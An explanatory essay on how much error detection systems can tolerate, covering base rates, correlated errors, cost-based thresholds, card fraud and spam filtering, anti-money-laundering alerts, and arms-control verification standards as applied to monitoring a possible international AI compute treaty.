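# How many errors can monitoring tolerate? Fraud and spam detection, arms control verification and AI treaties

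## What kinds of error does a detection system make, and how are they traded against each other?

A detection system is a procedure for finding rule-breaking among mostly innocent activity. Card networks run such systems on payments, and email providers run them on messages. Nuclear inspectors check declared stocks of uranium and plutonium, and researchers are now designing monitors that could detect whether a country is training AI models that a treaty forbids.

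All of these systems make two kinds of error. A miss is a violation that the system does not flag, and a false alarm is a flag on activity that breaks no rule. The detection probability is the chance that the system flags a violation of a stated size, so the probability of a miss is one minus the detection probability. The false alarm probability is the chance that it flags an innocent case. In practice no system eliminates either error, and the people who run or rely on one have to agree on an error budget, which is the rate of each error they will accept.

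An AI treaty might limit very large training runs and undeclared data centres. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which name a limit above which training would be banned. Those limits are between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP in total, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the monitor's job into confirming that declared chips are used as their owner says and confirming that there are no undeclared chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) sets similar goals. Much of the evidence for either job is indirect, and innocent activity produces similar evidence. A data centre with the computing capacity of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts around the clock, but so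 can a paper mill or a cryptocurrency mine. The monitor, like a spam filter, therefore has to set a threshold for how suspicious something must look before it is flagged.

### One threshold, two errors

Many detectors give each case a score and flag those above a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) shows how sharply reducing one kind of error can increase the other. Kimpson clamped a current probe to the power supply of one AI chip and fitted a model to the current drawn during permitted work. The model then scored later stretches of current by how much they differed from permitted work. One version was fitted to only one permitted task, generating text. With a low alarm threshold, this version flagged every window in which training ran alongside permitted work, but it was also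 in alarm for 99.97% of the time that the chip sat idle, even though the test's rules allowed idling. When Kimpson raised the threshold without changing the model, the false alarms stopped, but the monitor missed all 188 episodes of hidden training.

Engineers plot this trade as a receiver operating characteristic, or ROC curve, a tool from wartime radar. Detection probability goes on one axis and false alarm probability on the other. As McHugh (2000), in *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems*, explains, one end of the curve is a detector that flags nothing and the other is a detector that flags everything. Choosing a threshold means choosing a point on the curve. It cannot make the curve any better, but better evidence can. When Kimpson's model had learned all the permitted tasks, it caught all 188 episodes and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. (This was one small AI model on one chip,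 and the evasions did not adapt to the detector, so the result is a favourable case.)

### Base rates

Suppose a monitor watches 1,000 sites and exactly one is breaking the rules. The monitor flags a violating site with probability 95% and an innocent site with probability 5%. Both figures sound respectable. But there are 999 innocent sites, and 5% of 999 is about 50. The chance that any particular flagged site is guilty is

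0.95 / (0.95 + 49.95) ≈ 1.9%.

A thousand sites is about the right scale, since Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide.

The culprit is the base rate, the share of all monitored cases that really are violations. Odds make this easier to see. Before any flag, the odds that a given site is the violator are 1 to 999. A flag multiplies the odds by the ratio of the two probabilities, 0.95 / 0.05 = 19, and 19 to 999 is still a long shot. Perfect detection would hardly help, since it moves the answer from 1.9% to 2.0%. Cutting false alarms helps a great deal, as these figures for a constant 95% detection probability show:

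| False alarm probability per site | Innocent sites flagged | Chance that a flagged site is guilty |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 1.9% |
| 1% | 10 | 8.7% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 49% |
| 0.01% | 0.1 | 90% |

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about break-ins to computer networks. He imagined a small network with two attempted intrusions a day. If its security officer tolerates 100 false alarms a day, only about 2% of alarms are real, and Axelsson expected the officer to stop caring about them. He cited studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills, which suggest that most people stop trusting an alarm by the time half of its warnings are false. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, wrote that Axelsson's argument still held two decades later.

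Flags that each carry a 2% chance of guilt are still useful if a closer look takes little effort. They cut 1,000 candidates to about 51, and a site without a flag has only about a 1 in 19,000 chance of being the violator. I think the bigger problem in the treaty case is that nobody knows the base rate. An email provider can estimate it from yesterday's mail, but a treaty monitor might face one violator or none, and would get a list of about 50 sites either way.

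### Errors that share a cause

The natural remedy is to check the flagged sites again by another method. If the second method has the same error rates and errs independently of the first, a second flag multiplies the odds of guilt by 19 again, which raises the chance of guilt to 27%. A third such flag raises it to 87%. The number of flags required before acting works like a threshold. Requiring all three catches a violator only 86% of the time, while acting on any one almost never misses a violator but flags 14% of innocent sites.

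All of this depends on the errors being independent. If the first method flags a paper mill because of its steady power use, a second power meter will flag the mill too, and the second flag adds no information.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much such overlap can cost. Nine AI models from seven model families answered 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and Kohli marked them against the majority view of 100 people. Each model was wrong on roughly a third of the questions. Had they erred independently, fewer than one question should have defeated all nine. In fact 51 did. Kohli converts the overlap into a number of effective votes,

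n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. With k = 9 and φ = 0.391, n comes to about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never push it past 1/φ, or about 2.6. Some of those questions were ones on which people disagreed, so a few of the "errors" may be arguable, but Kohli found that shared difficulty explained only about 7% of the panel's shortfall in accuracy. Better models may not fix this either: *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors.

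The same arithmetic applies to sensors and inspectors, although the figure of 2.2 for language models does not. Baker and colleagues propose six "largely independent" layers of AI verification, ranging from security features inside chips to whistleblower programmes and national intelligence. If each layer missed 10% of violations and the layers were fully independent, all six together would miss one violation in a million. But if a common cause made all six fail in 2% of cases, the combined system would miss at least 2% of violations, however good the layers were otherwise. Many of the technologies do not exist yet, so for now their independence is a design goal.

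### A rate needs a unit

DARPA, the US defence research agency, set a false alarm goal of 0.1% for intrusion detectors. McHugh objected that the agency needed to say what the 0.1% was a percentage of. A detector that makes a million decisions a day could meet the goal and still raise 1,000 false alarms daily. He also criticised charts that gave false alarms per day without the volume of traffic, because the same detector on a busier network could produce ten or a hundred times as many.

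Kimpson's results show that an error rate can look low or high depending on the unit. After learning all the permitted tasks, the monitor wrongly flagged 0.6% of five-second windows during text generation, or about four an hour. Kimpson sounded an alarm only when three of five successive windows were flagged, which left one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, one chip would produce about 1,000 false alarms a year, and a data centre with 10,000 separately monitored chips would produce about 10 million. This extrapolation rests on a single alarm, so the true rate could be far lower or several times higher.

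Inspections raise the same issue. If each inspection has a 5% chance of a false alarm, and errors are independent from month to month, an innocent site inspected monthly has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Across 1,000 such sites, there would be an average of 600 false alarms a year. Detection probabilities also depend on the time period. A system with a 95% chance of noticing a violation within a year may have a poor chance of noticing it in the first week.

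### Weighing the two costs

How likely must a violation be before it makes sense to act? Let p be the probability of a violation, given all the evidence. Let C_false be the cost of acting against an innocent party and C_miss the cost of failing to act against a guilty one, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Acting then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false, because it goes wrong only if the party is innocent. Holding back has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Acting is the cheaper choice when

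(1 − p) × C_false < p × C_miss,

which rearranges to

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

*Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* (Ling and Sheng, 2008) derives the probability of guilt above which acting is justified. If a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful, this threshold is 50%. If a miss is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold falls to 1%. It can therefore be right to act against someone who is probably innocent. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the example of a bank that refuses a large card payment even though the payment is most likely legitimate. *The threshold model revisited* describes a version of the rule for medicine, in which a doctor should treat a patient if the probability of disease is above a threshold. The flagged site in the earlier example has a 1.9% chance of guilt, so acting makes sense only if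 a miss is more than about 53 times as harmful as a false alarm.

Ling and Sheng show that one can assume correct decisions cost nothing, because subtracting their cost from the cost of the error gives the same answer. Elkan warns that every cost must be measured from the same baseline. He found that the cost table for a well-known set of bank loan data broke this rule by treating the refusal of a good customer as if money had left the bank.

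Ling and Sheng also point out that base rates and costs are interchangeable. Doubling the base rate has the same effect on the decision as doubling the cost of a miss. Two governments could thus disagree about how strict a monitor should be for different reasons, one because it thinks cheating is common and the other because it thinks cheating would be disastrous. Data on past violations might change the first government's mind, but probably not the second's.

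### Alert, referral, finding

The cost rule doesn't specify what "acting" means. Under a treaty, the monitor could raise an alert, which only it sees, make a referral, which puts a question to the monitored party, or issue a finding, which formally concludes that the party broke a treaty rule. A false alert wastes some of an analyst's time, but a false finding could wreck the agreement.

Each stage therefore needs its own threshold for the chance of guilt. Suppose, for illustration, that a miss does 100 units of harm. If a needless check by an analyst does 1 unit, the threshold for checking is about 1%. If a needless question to a foreign government does 10, the threshold for asking is about 9%. If a false accusation does 100, the threshold for accusing is 50%. An analyst should check the site with a 1.9% chance of guilt, but that is the only step justified until further evidence comes in.

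Kimpson compares alarms from the current probe to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which prompts an investigation but proves nothing by itself. The operator may have made an honest error or had a good reason to depart from the declared work. According to Baker and colleagues, a monitor with an ambiguous result could ask for clarification, then investigate a particular facility, then use more intrusive methods than the treaty normally allows. In an extreme case, it could demand that the party switch off its chips during the investigation. A shutdown would be very expensive for an innocent party, and the expense would come before any formal finding.

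The final stage is a finding of non-compliance, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines as a state's violation of its obligations under its safeguards agreement. The agency's glossary states that absolute assurance is impossible, so the error budget cannot be zero even at this stage, but it can be far smaller than the budget for alerts. If analysts could clear 45 of the 50 innocent sites in the example from records they already hold, governments would face about six questions, five of them about innocent sites. Good answers to those five would leave no false findings.

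## What losses and wrong refusals do card networks and email providers accept?

Card networks and email providers run two of the busiest detection systems in the world, and both accept a steady level of error as part of normal operation. Payment firms measure the fraud they miss and operate under published limits on it. Those limits do not cover the honest payments they refuse, which they measure much less carefully.

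### How much card fraud gets through

The usual worldwide figures come from the Nilson Report, a card industry newsletter. Its *Card Fraud Losses Worldwide 2024* (2025) puts total card volume for 2024, purchases and cash withdrawals combined, at $51.92 trillion. Its *Nilson in the news* (2026) puts that year's fraud losses at $33.41 billion, or 6.43 cents per $100, down from 6.58 cents the year before. The United States had 26% of the volume and 42% of the losses, according to a Nilson press release carried in Mammoth Times' *Global Card Fraud Losses at $33 Billion* (2026). That works out at about 10 cents per $100 in the US and 5 cents elsewhere.

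European payment firms must report fraud by law, and the European Banking Authority (EBA) and the European Central Bank (ECB) compile the results. Their *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* gives a card fraud rate of 0.033% by value for 2024. In Britain, the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* from UK Finance, the banks' trade body, puts card fraud at £594.9 million in 2025, or 0.057% of spending. AusPayNet's *FY25 Payment Fraud Snapshot* covers Australia in the year to June 2025.

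| Card payments | Fraud as a share of spending | Source |
|---|---|---|
| World, 2024 | 0.064% | Nilson Report |
| Europe, 2024, all | 0.033% | EBA and ECB |
| Europe, 2024, in person | 0.007% | EBA and ECB |
| Europe, 2024, remote | 0.091% | EBA and ECB |
| UK, 2025, all | 0.057% | UK Finance |
| Australia, remote, domestic | 0.075% | AusPayNet |
| Australia, remote, overseas | 1.075% | AusPayNet |

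The sources count slightly different things; for example, Nilson includes cash withdrawals, which the EBA and ECB report separately. Still, the overall fraud rates all lie between three and seven cents per $100, and they vary much more by kind of payment. Remote payments, which are mostly online, made up about 28% of European card spending but 83% of the fraud. Overseas online shops took 3% of Australian card spending but accounted for 52% of the fraud.

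These figures are shares of all spending rather than of attempted fraud, so they are not miss rates. The British data allow a rough estimate of one. Banks stopped £1.33 billion of attempted card fraud in 2025 and failed to stop £594.9 million, so they missed about 31% by value. Because attempted fraud came to less than 0.2% of spending, a 69% detection rate is good enough here, though it would look poor in most settings. The 69% also relies on the banks' own count of the fraud they stopped, and a thief who fails with one card and then succeeds with another may well be counted in both totals.

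### How many honest payments banks refuse

The payments news site PYMNTS defines a false decline as a legitimate card payment that a bank or merchant refuses because it mistakes the payment for fraud. The evidence on how often this happens is poor.

Datos Insights' *The Smart Approval Advantage* (2026) puts the worldwide cost of wrong refusals at $213 billion in 2025, more than six times Nilson's figure for fraud. If that sum is the value of the refused sales, it amounts to about 0.4% of card volume. Datos sells research to card issuers and uses the figure to open a pitch for approving more payments. Other estimates of the ratio vary widely. Finextra's *Are false declines costing you more than actual fraud?* cites a JP Morgan article in which false declines make up 19% of the total cost of fraud and actual fraud losses 7%, a ratio of under three to one. An older American report, covered in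 Digital Transactions' *Lost Sales From Unfounded Rejections Dwarfs Actual Fraud Losses, Report Says*, compared $118 billion of refused sales with $9 billion of fraud, or thirteen to one. Financial IT's *False Declines Are Quietly Costing Merchants More Than Fraud Itself* (2025) cites a figure of 75 to one from Chargebacks911, a company whose business is payment disputes.

Some of the spread comes from counting refused sales as lost sales. Datos itself notes that many cardholders use another card instead. The shop then loses nothing, though the bank that refused may lose a customer. Even when the sale is lost, the shop loses only its profit on the goods, not their full price.

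Figures can also change meaning when one source repeats another. According to the PYMNTS study, produced with the payment firm Nuvei, 11% of online payments to US firms fail, including those that fail because of an empty account or a mistyped card number. The Finextra post cites a blog by Worldpay, another payment firm, for the claim that 11% of US online transactions are *falsely declined*. The two figures may be independent, but it looks more likely that someone misreported "failed" as "falsely declined".

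Surveys of cardholders can count wrong refusals without having to price them. The report in Digital Transactions found that 15% of US cardholders had a payment wrongly refused in a year, while Javelin Strategy's *Addressing the Threat of False Positive Declines* put the share of consumers at 6.7% in 2017. Visa's *2026 Global eCommerce Payments & Fraud Report* (2026) draws on a survey of more than 1,200 online merchants. According to a summary by Visa Acceptance Solutions, the Visa business that sells fraud tools to merchants, it shows false positives still rising while fraud fell for a second year. That would be consistent with merchants having tightened their thresholds, but the survey records merchants' perceptions, and a merchant rarely learns whether a customer it turned away was honest.

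False declines are harder to measure than missed fraud, because fraud eventually shows up on somebody's statement, while a blocked payment leaves no evidence of whether it was legitimate. False declines probably cost more than fraud, since every estimate points that way, but every estimate comes from a firm with something to sell, and how many times more they cost is unknown.

### The cost rule at the checkout

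The decision about a single payment is easier to analyse. Suppose that refusing a good payment costs $5 in lost profit and goodwill, and that missing a fraud costs $100. Under the cost rule from the previous section, a bank should block when the chance of fraud exceeds

5 / (5 + 100) ≈ 4.8%.

Of the payments exactly at this threshold, 20 out of 21 are honest. In the British data, roughly one pound in 540 is attempted fraud, so the signs of fraud must still raise the odds about 27-fold before blocking a payment is worthwhile.

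The threshold should also be lower for larger payments. If a missed fraud costs the full price and a wrong refusal still costs $5, the bank should block a $20 payment only above a 20% chance of fraud, but a $1,000 payment above 0.5%. A bank that follows this rule will knowingly let some small frauds through. In Britain, the average card fraud fell from £410 in 2015 to £158 in 2025, while the number of cases rose to a record 3.78 million. UK Finance attributes the smaller losses to extra security checks. Laxer thresholds on small payments would also push thieves toward smaller frauds, and the data cannot separate the two effects.

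The $5 is the total cost of a false alarm to everyone involved, and the card issuer that makes the decision pays only part of it. When the issuer refuses a sale, it loses a small fee, while the shop loses its profit. An issuer that considers only its own costs might therefore put the cost of a false alarm at $1 and block any sale with at least a 1% chance of fraud. A shop that has to repay every fraud and pay penalties may also become too strict.

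### The limits in writing

Visa sets limits for merchants and for acquirers, the banks that process merchants' payments. Visa (2025) uses one monthly ratio for remote payments:

(fraud reports + disputes) / settled payments.

In the US, Canada, the EU and the Asia-Pacific region, a merchant breaches the limit at 1.5% if it also has at least 1,500 fraud reports and disputes that month. The limit was 2.2% until 1 April 2026. An acquirer breaches its limit at 0.5% across all its merchants and enters a stricter category at 0.7%. A fraudulent payment can count twice, once when the cardholder's bank reports it and again when the cardholder disputes it.

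Visa waives its fees for a first breach of the limit in twelve months and then charges $8 for every fraud report or dispute, according to *Update to the Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program (VAMP)*, a help page from the payment firm Checkout.com. At that rate, a merchant with 200,000 payments and 3,000 reports and disputes in a month would owe $24,000. A merchant with 50,000 payments could have 1,400 reports and disputes, a rate of 2.8%, without breaching the limit, because 1,400 is below the 1,500 floor. The floor protects small merchants from penalties over a few bad sales, when the ratio would mostly reflect chance.

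Mastercard's chargeback programme has worked in much the same way for some years. A merchant enters it when chargebacks (payments that a bank reverses after a dispute) reach both 100 and 1.5% of transactions in a month, and a harsher tier applies at 300 and 3%.

These limits are far above normal rates. Fraud affects about 0.068% of European remote card payments by number, and a merchant at Visa's limit has a rate about 22 times as high, though Visa's measure also counts disputes over goods that never arrived. The limit is meant to identify merchants whose controls have failed, so it is a poor guide to how much loss a well-run merchant should accept.

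The European Union has a tighter rule. Its payment firms must normally apply strong customer authentication, which means that the customer proves their identity in two ways, for example with a password and a code sent to their phone. A firm may skip this step for a remote payment that looks low-risk, as long as the firm's overall fraud rate stays at or below a reference rate. The regulation, on the EU's law portal EUR-Lex, sets these rates:

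| Payment up to | Reference rate, cards | Reference rate, bank transfers |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

The firm calculates its fraud rate by dividing the value of its fraudulent remote payments, including any money it recovered, by the value of all its remote payments of that type over 90 days. According to the EBA's answer to a firm's question, a card payment of €100 or less qualifies for the exemption if the firm's card fraud rate is 0.13% or lower. A firm that exceeds a limit must tell its regulator at once. If it exceeds the limit for two consecutive quarters, it loses the exemption for that band of payments. It can use the exemption again after one quarter at or below the limit.

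A firm with the European average fraud rate of 0.091% could therefore skip the extra step for payments up to €100, but not up to €250. To skip it up to €500, the firm would need a rate about a ninth of the average. In line with the cost rule, the table sets lower permitted fraud rates for larger payments. At the €100, €250 and €500 limits, the permitted fraud comes to 13 cents, 15 cents and 5 cents per payment.

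The EBA and ECB found that remote card payments made under the exemption had fraud rates of 0.08% to 0.09% in 2024, about the same as remote card payments in general. Europe's payment firms used the exemption for around 29% of the remote card payments that went without the extra step.

Firms that use the exemptions must record their fraud, their average payment and how often they use each exemption, but the rule doesn't require them to record how many honest customers they turned away. A firm can keep its fraud rate down by refusing anything unusual, and its regulator would see the low fraud rate but not the wrong refusals.

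A new EU payment law is close to adoption but has not yet changed these numbers. Berryman's *Two EU sites, two clocks* (2026) reports that the Council, which represents the member states, adopted its position on 29 October by 27 votes to none. A European Parliament committee backed the law on 1 December, and The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026) gives 14 December as the date of the final vote. The law will apply 21 months after it enters into force, according to HSF Kramer's *The new EU payments rulebook*, so not before autumn 2028. The lawyers Zammit and Savona write that the agreed text keeps the low-risk exemption and makes the EBA responsible for updating the technical standards. Those standards contain the reference rates, so any new figures will probably come from the EBA.

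### Who pays, and asking instead of refusing

EU law usually makes the bank pay first. A Polish woman lost about €700 after entering her bank login on a fake website, and her bank refused a refund, blaming her gross negligence. On 15 October 2026 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in her case that a bank must refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, even if it believes the customer was grossly negligent (*Payment services*, 2026). The bank may then try to recover the money from the customer, but it must prove the negligence. It can withhold the refund only if it reasonably suspects the customer of fraud, and it must report that suspicion to the authorities.

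Practice in Europe has been less generous. Customers bore 38% of card fraud losses in 2024, and the share ranged from 12% in some countries to more than 87% in others. The EBA and ECB suspect that some countries interpret "authorised" and "gross negligence" in ways that favour the banks. British customers fare better, and UK Finance expects banks to refund them in almost all cases of card fraud.

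A firm that uses the low-risk exemption gains from a smoother checkout but accepts liability for unauthorised payments that go through under it. It therefore has a reason to ask for authentication when a payment looks doubtful.

Extra authentication gives the bank a third choice between approval and refusal. Suppose, with invented but plausible figures, that asking for a code costs 50 cents in annoyance and abandoned purchases, and that it stops 90% of fraud. Keep the earlier costs of $5 and $100. With a probability of fraud p, the expected costs are:

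- approve: 100p
- ask: 0.50(1 − p) + 10p
- refuse: 5(1 − p)

Asking the customer a question costs the bank least when p, the chance that the customer is a thief, is between 0.6% and 31%. Below that range the bank does better to approve, and above it to refuse. Without the option to ask, the bank had to refuse everything above 4.8%. Honest customers to whom the bank gives a 10% or 20% chance of being thieves now get a question they can answer in seconds. This is like a treaty monitor referring a suspicious case for further inquiry instead of finding a violation.

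The gain depends on how well the question separates thieves from customers. UK Finance reports that criminals now trick people into reading out their one-time codes. If the code stopped only half of fraud, the bank should start refusing at 8% instead of 31%. In 2024, card payments within Europe that skipped strong authentication had twice the fraud rate of those that used it. That comparison probably understates the benefit, since firms tend to skip the step when a payment looks safe. Among bank transfers, the authenticated ones show more fraud, which the EBA and ECB attribute to firms asking for authentication on riskier transfers.

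### Spam filters and the reversible mistake

In email, by contrast, blocking a good message is worse than letting spam through, because a spam message wastes a few seconds while a lost invoice or job offer can do real damage. If losing a good message is 50 times as bad as seeing a spam message, then under the cost rule the filter should delete only messages that are at least 98% likely to be spam.

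Recipients can still open the spam folder and recover a message, so a wrong decision causes a delay or a brief search. If that is only three times as bad as seeing spam, the threshold for hiding a message drops to a 75% chance that it is spam, and the filter can hide far more mail without doing much harm. Providers reject mail outright only when they are nearly sure it is spam. When a recipient recovers a message, the filter also gets feedback on its mistake, which a bank lacks after a false decline.

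Google says that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. That rate doesn't show how often Gmail mistakes wanted mail for spam, but in 2015 Google reported that less than 0.05% of wanted mail went to the spam folder and that spam made up less than 0.1% of the average inbox. At a rate of 0.05%, someone who gets 40 wanted messages a day would have about seven sent to the spam folder in a year. The figures are old and come from Google itself, and outsiders cannot check them.

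Marketers report a much bigger problem. Validity, a firm that sells help with reaching inboxes, has estimated that about one marketing email in six never gets there. This contradicts Google's claim less than it seems to, because Google defines wanted mail by what the recipient wants, while Validity counts mail that the sender thinks it had permission to send. A good deal of the disputed sixth is mail that people signed up for and no longer care about. Whether hiding it is an error has no neutral answer, so a spam filter's false alarm rate is less well defined than a card fraud rate.

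Email providers also set limits for senders. Since February 2024 Google has told anyone who sends more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail accounts to keep spam complaints below 0.1% and never to reach 0.3%. Yahoo also uses 0.3%. A newsletter delivered to 10,000 inboxes would reach that limit with 30 complaints. Google stops helping senders above 0.3% with delivery problems until they have stayed below it for seven consecutive days. In May 2025 Microsoft began requiring large senders to its consumer addresses to prove their identity, but it did not publish a complaint percentage.

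People complain about messages in their inbox, so a sender's complaint rate can be low simply because a filter already hides most of its mail.

### Money laundering: many false alerts, kept private

Banks must also monitor accounts for money laundering and report suspicions to the authorities. In October 2024 TD Bank agreed to pay about $3 billion in the US over failures to do so. No bank faces a penalty on that scale for a needless alert, so banks set a very low threshold for alerts, as the cost rule predicts.

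The Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large US banks, surveyed 19 of them in 2018. They had reviewed about 16 million alerts in a year and filed some 640,000 suspicious activity reports, so about 4% of alerts led to a report. At the median bank, law enforcement followed up on about 4% of reports. Together, these rates imply that roughly one alert in 600 led to any visible police interest. The institute wanted lighter rules, but Europol, the EU's police agency, also found a low rate of follow-up. It concluded in 2017 that investigators took up only about 10% of the reports that European authorities received. Some of the other reports may still have been useful as background, so neither figure is strictly a false alarm rate.

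The system can tolerate this many false alerts because hardly anyone sees them. Analysts clear most of them in-house, and the law forbids the bank from telling a customer about a report. But this secrecy also makes a wrong conclusion very hard to correct. If a bank closes an account as a precaution, the customer is harmed and cannot contest the suspicion, because the bank may not disclose it.

### When a steady rate of error is tolerable

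British banks can tolerate missing 31% of attempted card fraud, by value, largely because no single miss matters much. The 3.78 million cases in 2025 averaged £158 each. Total fraud has stayed between 0.057% and 0.084% of spending since 2016, so a bank can predict next year's losses and build them into its prices. Customers report fraud quickly, banks refund it, and a wrongly refused customer can usually pay another way. Each of these conditions makes errors easier to tolerate, and errors do more harm in large scams, which lack them.

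In authorised fraud, criminals persuade victims to send the money themselves. British victims lost £576.4 million this way in 2025, an average of about £2,300, or 15 times the average card fraud. Some losses are much larger, and one could take a household's savings without threatening any bank. A low national loss rate does not reduce the harm to that household.

Banks also get feedback slowly. UK Finance notes that victims of investment and romance scams can take years to realise what has happened, so many of the cases in its 2025 figures began earlier. A bank that tunes its detector on confirmed cases is therefore partly learning methods from a few years ago. Warnings at the moment of payment don't help much either, because the victim trusts the recipient and goes ahead. The extra question worked for card fraud because it could tell the honest customer from the thief, but in a scam the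 honest customer makes the payment and answers correctly.

Mandatory refunds cover some of the losses from fraud that banks miss. British banks must now refund most scam victims, and they paid back 88% of eligible losses in the first year of the rules. But the consumer group Which? points out that the duty stops at £85,000 and excludes payments to overseas accounts. In the EU, customers bore about 85% of the losses from fraudulent bank transfers in 2024. The EU's new payment law would make banks refund scam victims only if they fell for a caller posing as their bank. Refunds also don't stop the money from reaching criminals. UK Finance, the banking trade body, complains that 66% of these frauds start online, on platforms that pay none of the cost. The banks have an obvious interest in saying so, but a platform that doesn't pay for the fraud it misses does have little reason to look for it.

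Refunding a victim is also not the same as recovering the stolen money. Between 2023 and 2024 the value of payment fraud in Europe rose by 17%, while losses after recoveries rose by 23%, which the EBA and ECB took as a sign that firms were recovering less of the stolen money. Even ordinary card fraud can be hard to reverse when it involves many charges. In June 2026 the Washington Post reported on a victim who had to fight to have 1,700 fraudulent charges removed.

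False alarms can fail the same tests. A newsletter in the spam folder is a trivial, reversible mistake for the recipient, but the same filter setting can hide thousands of a small business's invoices and offers at once, because the errors share a cause. The business may not find out, since messages sent to spam don't bounce, and its customers have no reason to check their spam folders. It has no contract with the provider and nobody to compensate it. During the 2020 US election campaign, researchers at North Carolina State University signed up 102 email accounts to candidates' mailing lists. Gmail sent 67.6% of the emails from right-wing candidates to spam but only 8.2% of those from left-wing candidates. Outlook sent most of both to spam, and more from the left. The study does not show that anyone intended this, and some of the emails may have belonged in spam. But a provider could keep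 its errors within 0.05% of all wanted mail and still hide most of one sender's messages.

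## What must an arms control monitor detect, and how soon?

The United States has judged most of its nuclear arms treaties by whether they are effectively verifiable, meaning that it could detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the violator the benefit. This standard is defined by the size of a violation and a deadline for detecting it, whereas card networks and email providers set a tolerable rate of errors. A treaty can meet the standard even if smaller violations may go undetected.

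American officials and their critics developed it in arguments over a few treaties, most of them with the Soviet Union or Russia. Few of those treaties are still in force:

| Treaty | What it limits or bans | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | All nuclear tests except underground ones | In force |
| SALT I interim agreement, 1972 | Launchers for long-range missiles | Expired in 1977 |
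| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | Missile defences | Ended in 2002, when the US withdrew |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Biological weapons | In force |
| SALT II, 1979 | Missile launchers and bombers | Never entered into force |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Ended in 2019, when the US withdrew |
| START, 1991 | Long-range nuclear forces, to 6,000 warheads each | Expired in 2009 |
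| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, 1996 | All nuclear tests | Never entered into force |
| New START, 2010 | Long-range nuclear forces, to 1,550 deployed warheads each | Expired in February 2026 |

### From "adequate" to "effective"

In the 1970s, US officials asked whether the SALT agreements were "adequately" verifiable. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, this meant high confidence that the US could detect militarily significant violations in time to offset the danger. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, told the Senate that SALT II put Soviet leaders in a "double bind", because cheating small enough to go undetected would have no military value and would hardly be worth the political risk, while the US would notice anything larger in time to act. *The politics of verification*, from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI,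 says three administrations defended the SALT treaties with this argument.

The Reagan administration thought the test was too lax. Its officials believed the Soviet Union broke some rules even when it gained no military advantage, and they wanted to detect and respond to those violations too. They replaced the standard of "adequate" verification with "effective" verification. Eugene Rostow, Reagan's first arms control director, also wanted treaties that were less likely to produce ambiguous situations.

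Paul Nitze, a senior arms control adviser, gave the best-known definition of what a monitor must detect, and how soon, while defending the INF Treaty. In a December 1987 speech, he said the US wanted to be sure the other side had not exceeded the limits "in any militarily significant way", and to detect such a violation "in time to respond as necessary". The speech is in a declassified CIA file, *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988). At the Senate hearings on the treaty, Nitze added that the response should "deny the other side the benefit of the violation". The hearing text appears in *Presidential Report to the Congress*, a paper by Hafemeister, a physicist who worked on these treaties for the Senate.

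Although "effective" was meant to be the stricter term, Nitze's definition of it is nearly the same as the old test for "adequate". The Congressional Research Service also found the two standards quite similar in practice, particularly when officials were asking the Senate to approve a treaty. In the 1992 hearings on START, Secretary of State James Baker repeated Nitze's definition but added a requirement to detect "patterns of marginal violations" that posed no immediate risk.

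Nitze's definition remained in use after the Cold War. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee drafted a condition for New START requiring the president to certify each year that the US would get "timely warning" of any Russian preparation to break out of the limits. A decade later, the Carnegie Endowment (2020) used the definition to defend that treaty.

### What each part of the definition requires

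What a monitor must detect depends on what counts as militarily significant, and US officials avoided putting a number on it. When the Senate considered START, the Joint Chiefs of Staff said the likely forms of cheating would matter little, but they declined to say how many hidden missiles would matter. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence complained about this in *Capability of the United States to Monitor Compliance with the START Treaty* (1992), saying it would have preferred the chiefs to set a level before the intelligence agencies published their list of feasible ways to cheat. The order matters because officials who already know what their sensors cannot detect may be tempted to call it insignificant.

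Stating how much cheating a monitor may miss creates a political problem. One proposed ban on making bomb material would have counted as adequately verifiable if a monitor could detect secret production equal to 10% of the US stockpile over ten years. That standard allows 1% a year, or about one tonne of plutonium, to go unnoticed. SIPRI equates this with at least 1,000 new weapons a year, which looks too high, because a tonne makes 125 weapons at the 8 kg each that the IAEA uses for planning. An extra 125 a year would barely change the balance between arsenals of tens of thousands, but it would still be hard to defend in public. Brown remarked that a president who called such a gap adequate would probably make the front page of the *New York Times*.

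The deadline depends on how fast a violation grows and how long a response takes:

time available to detect = time until the violation is significant − time needed to respond

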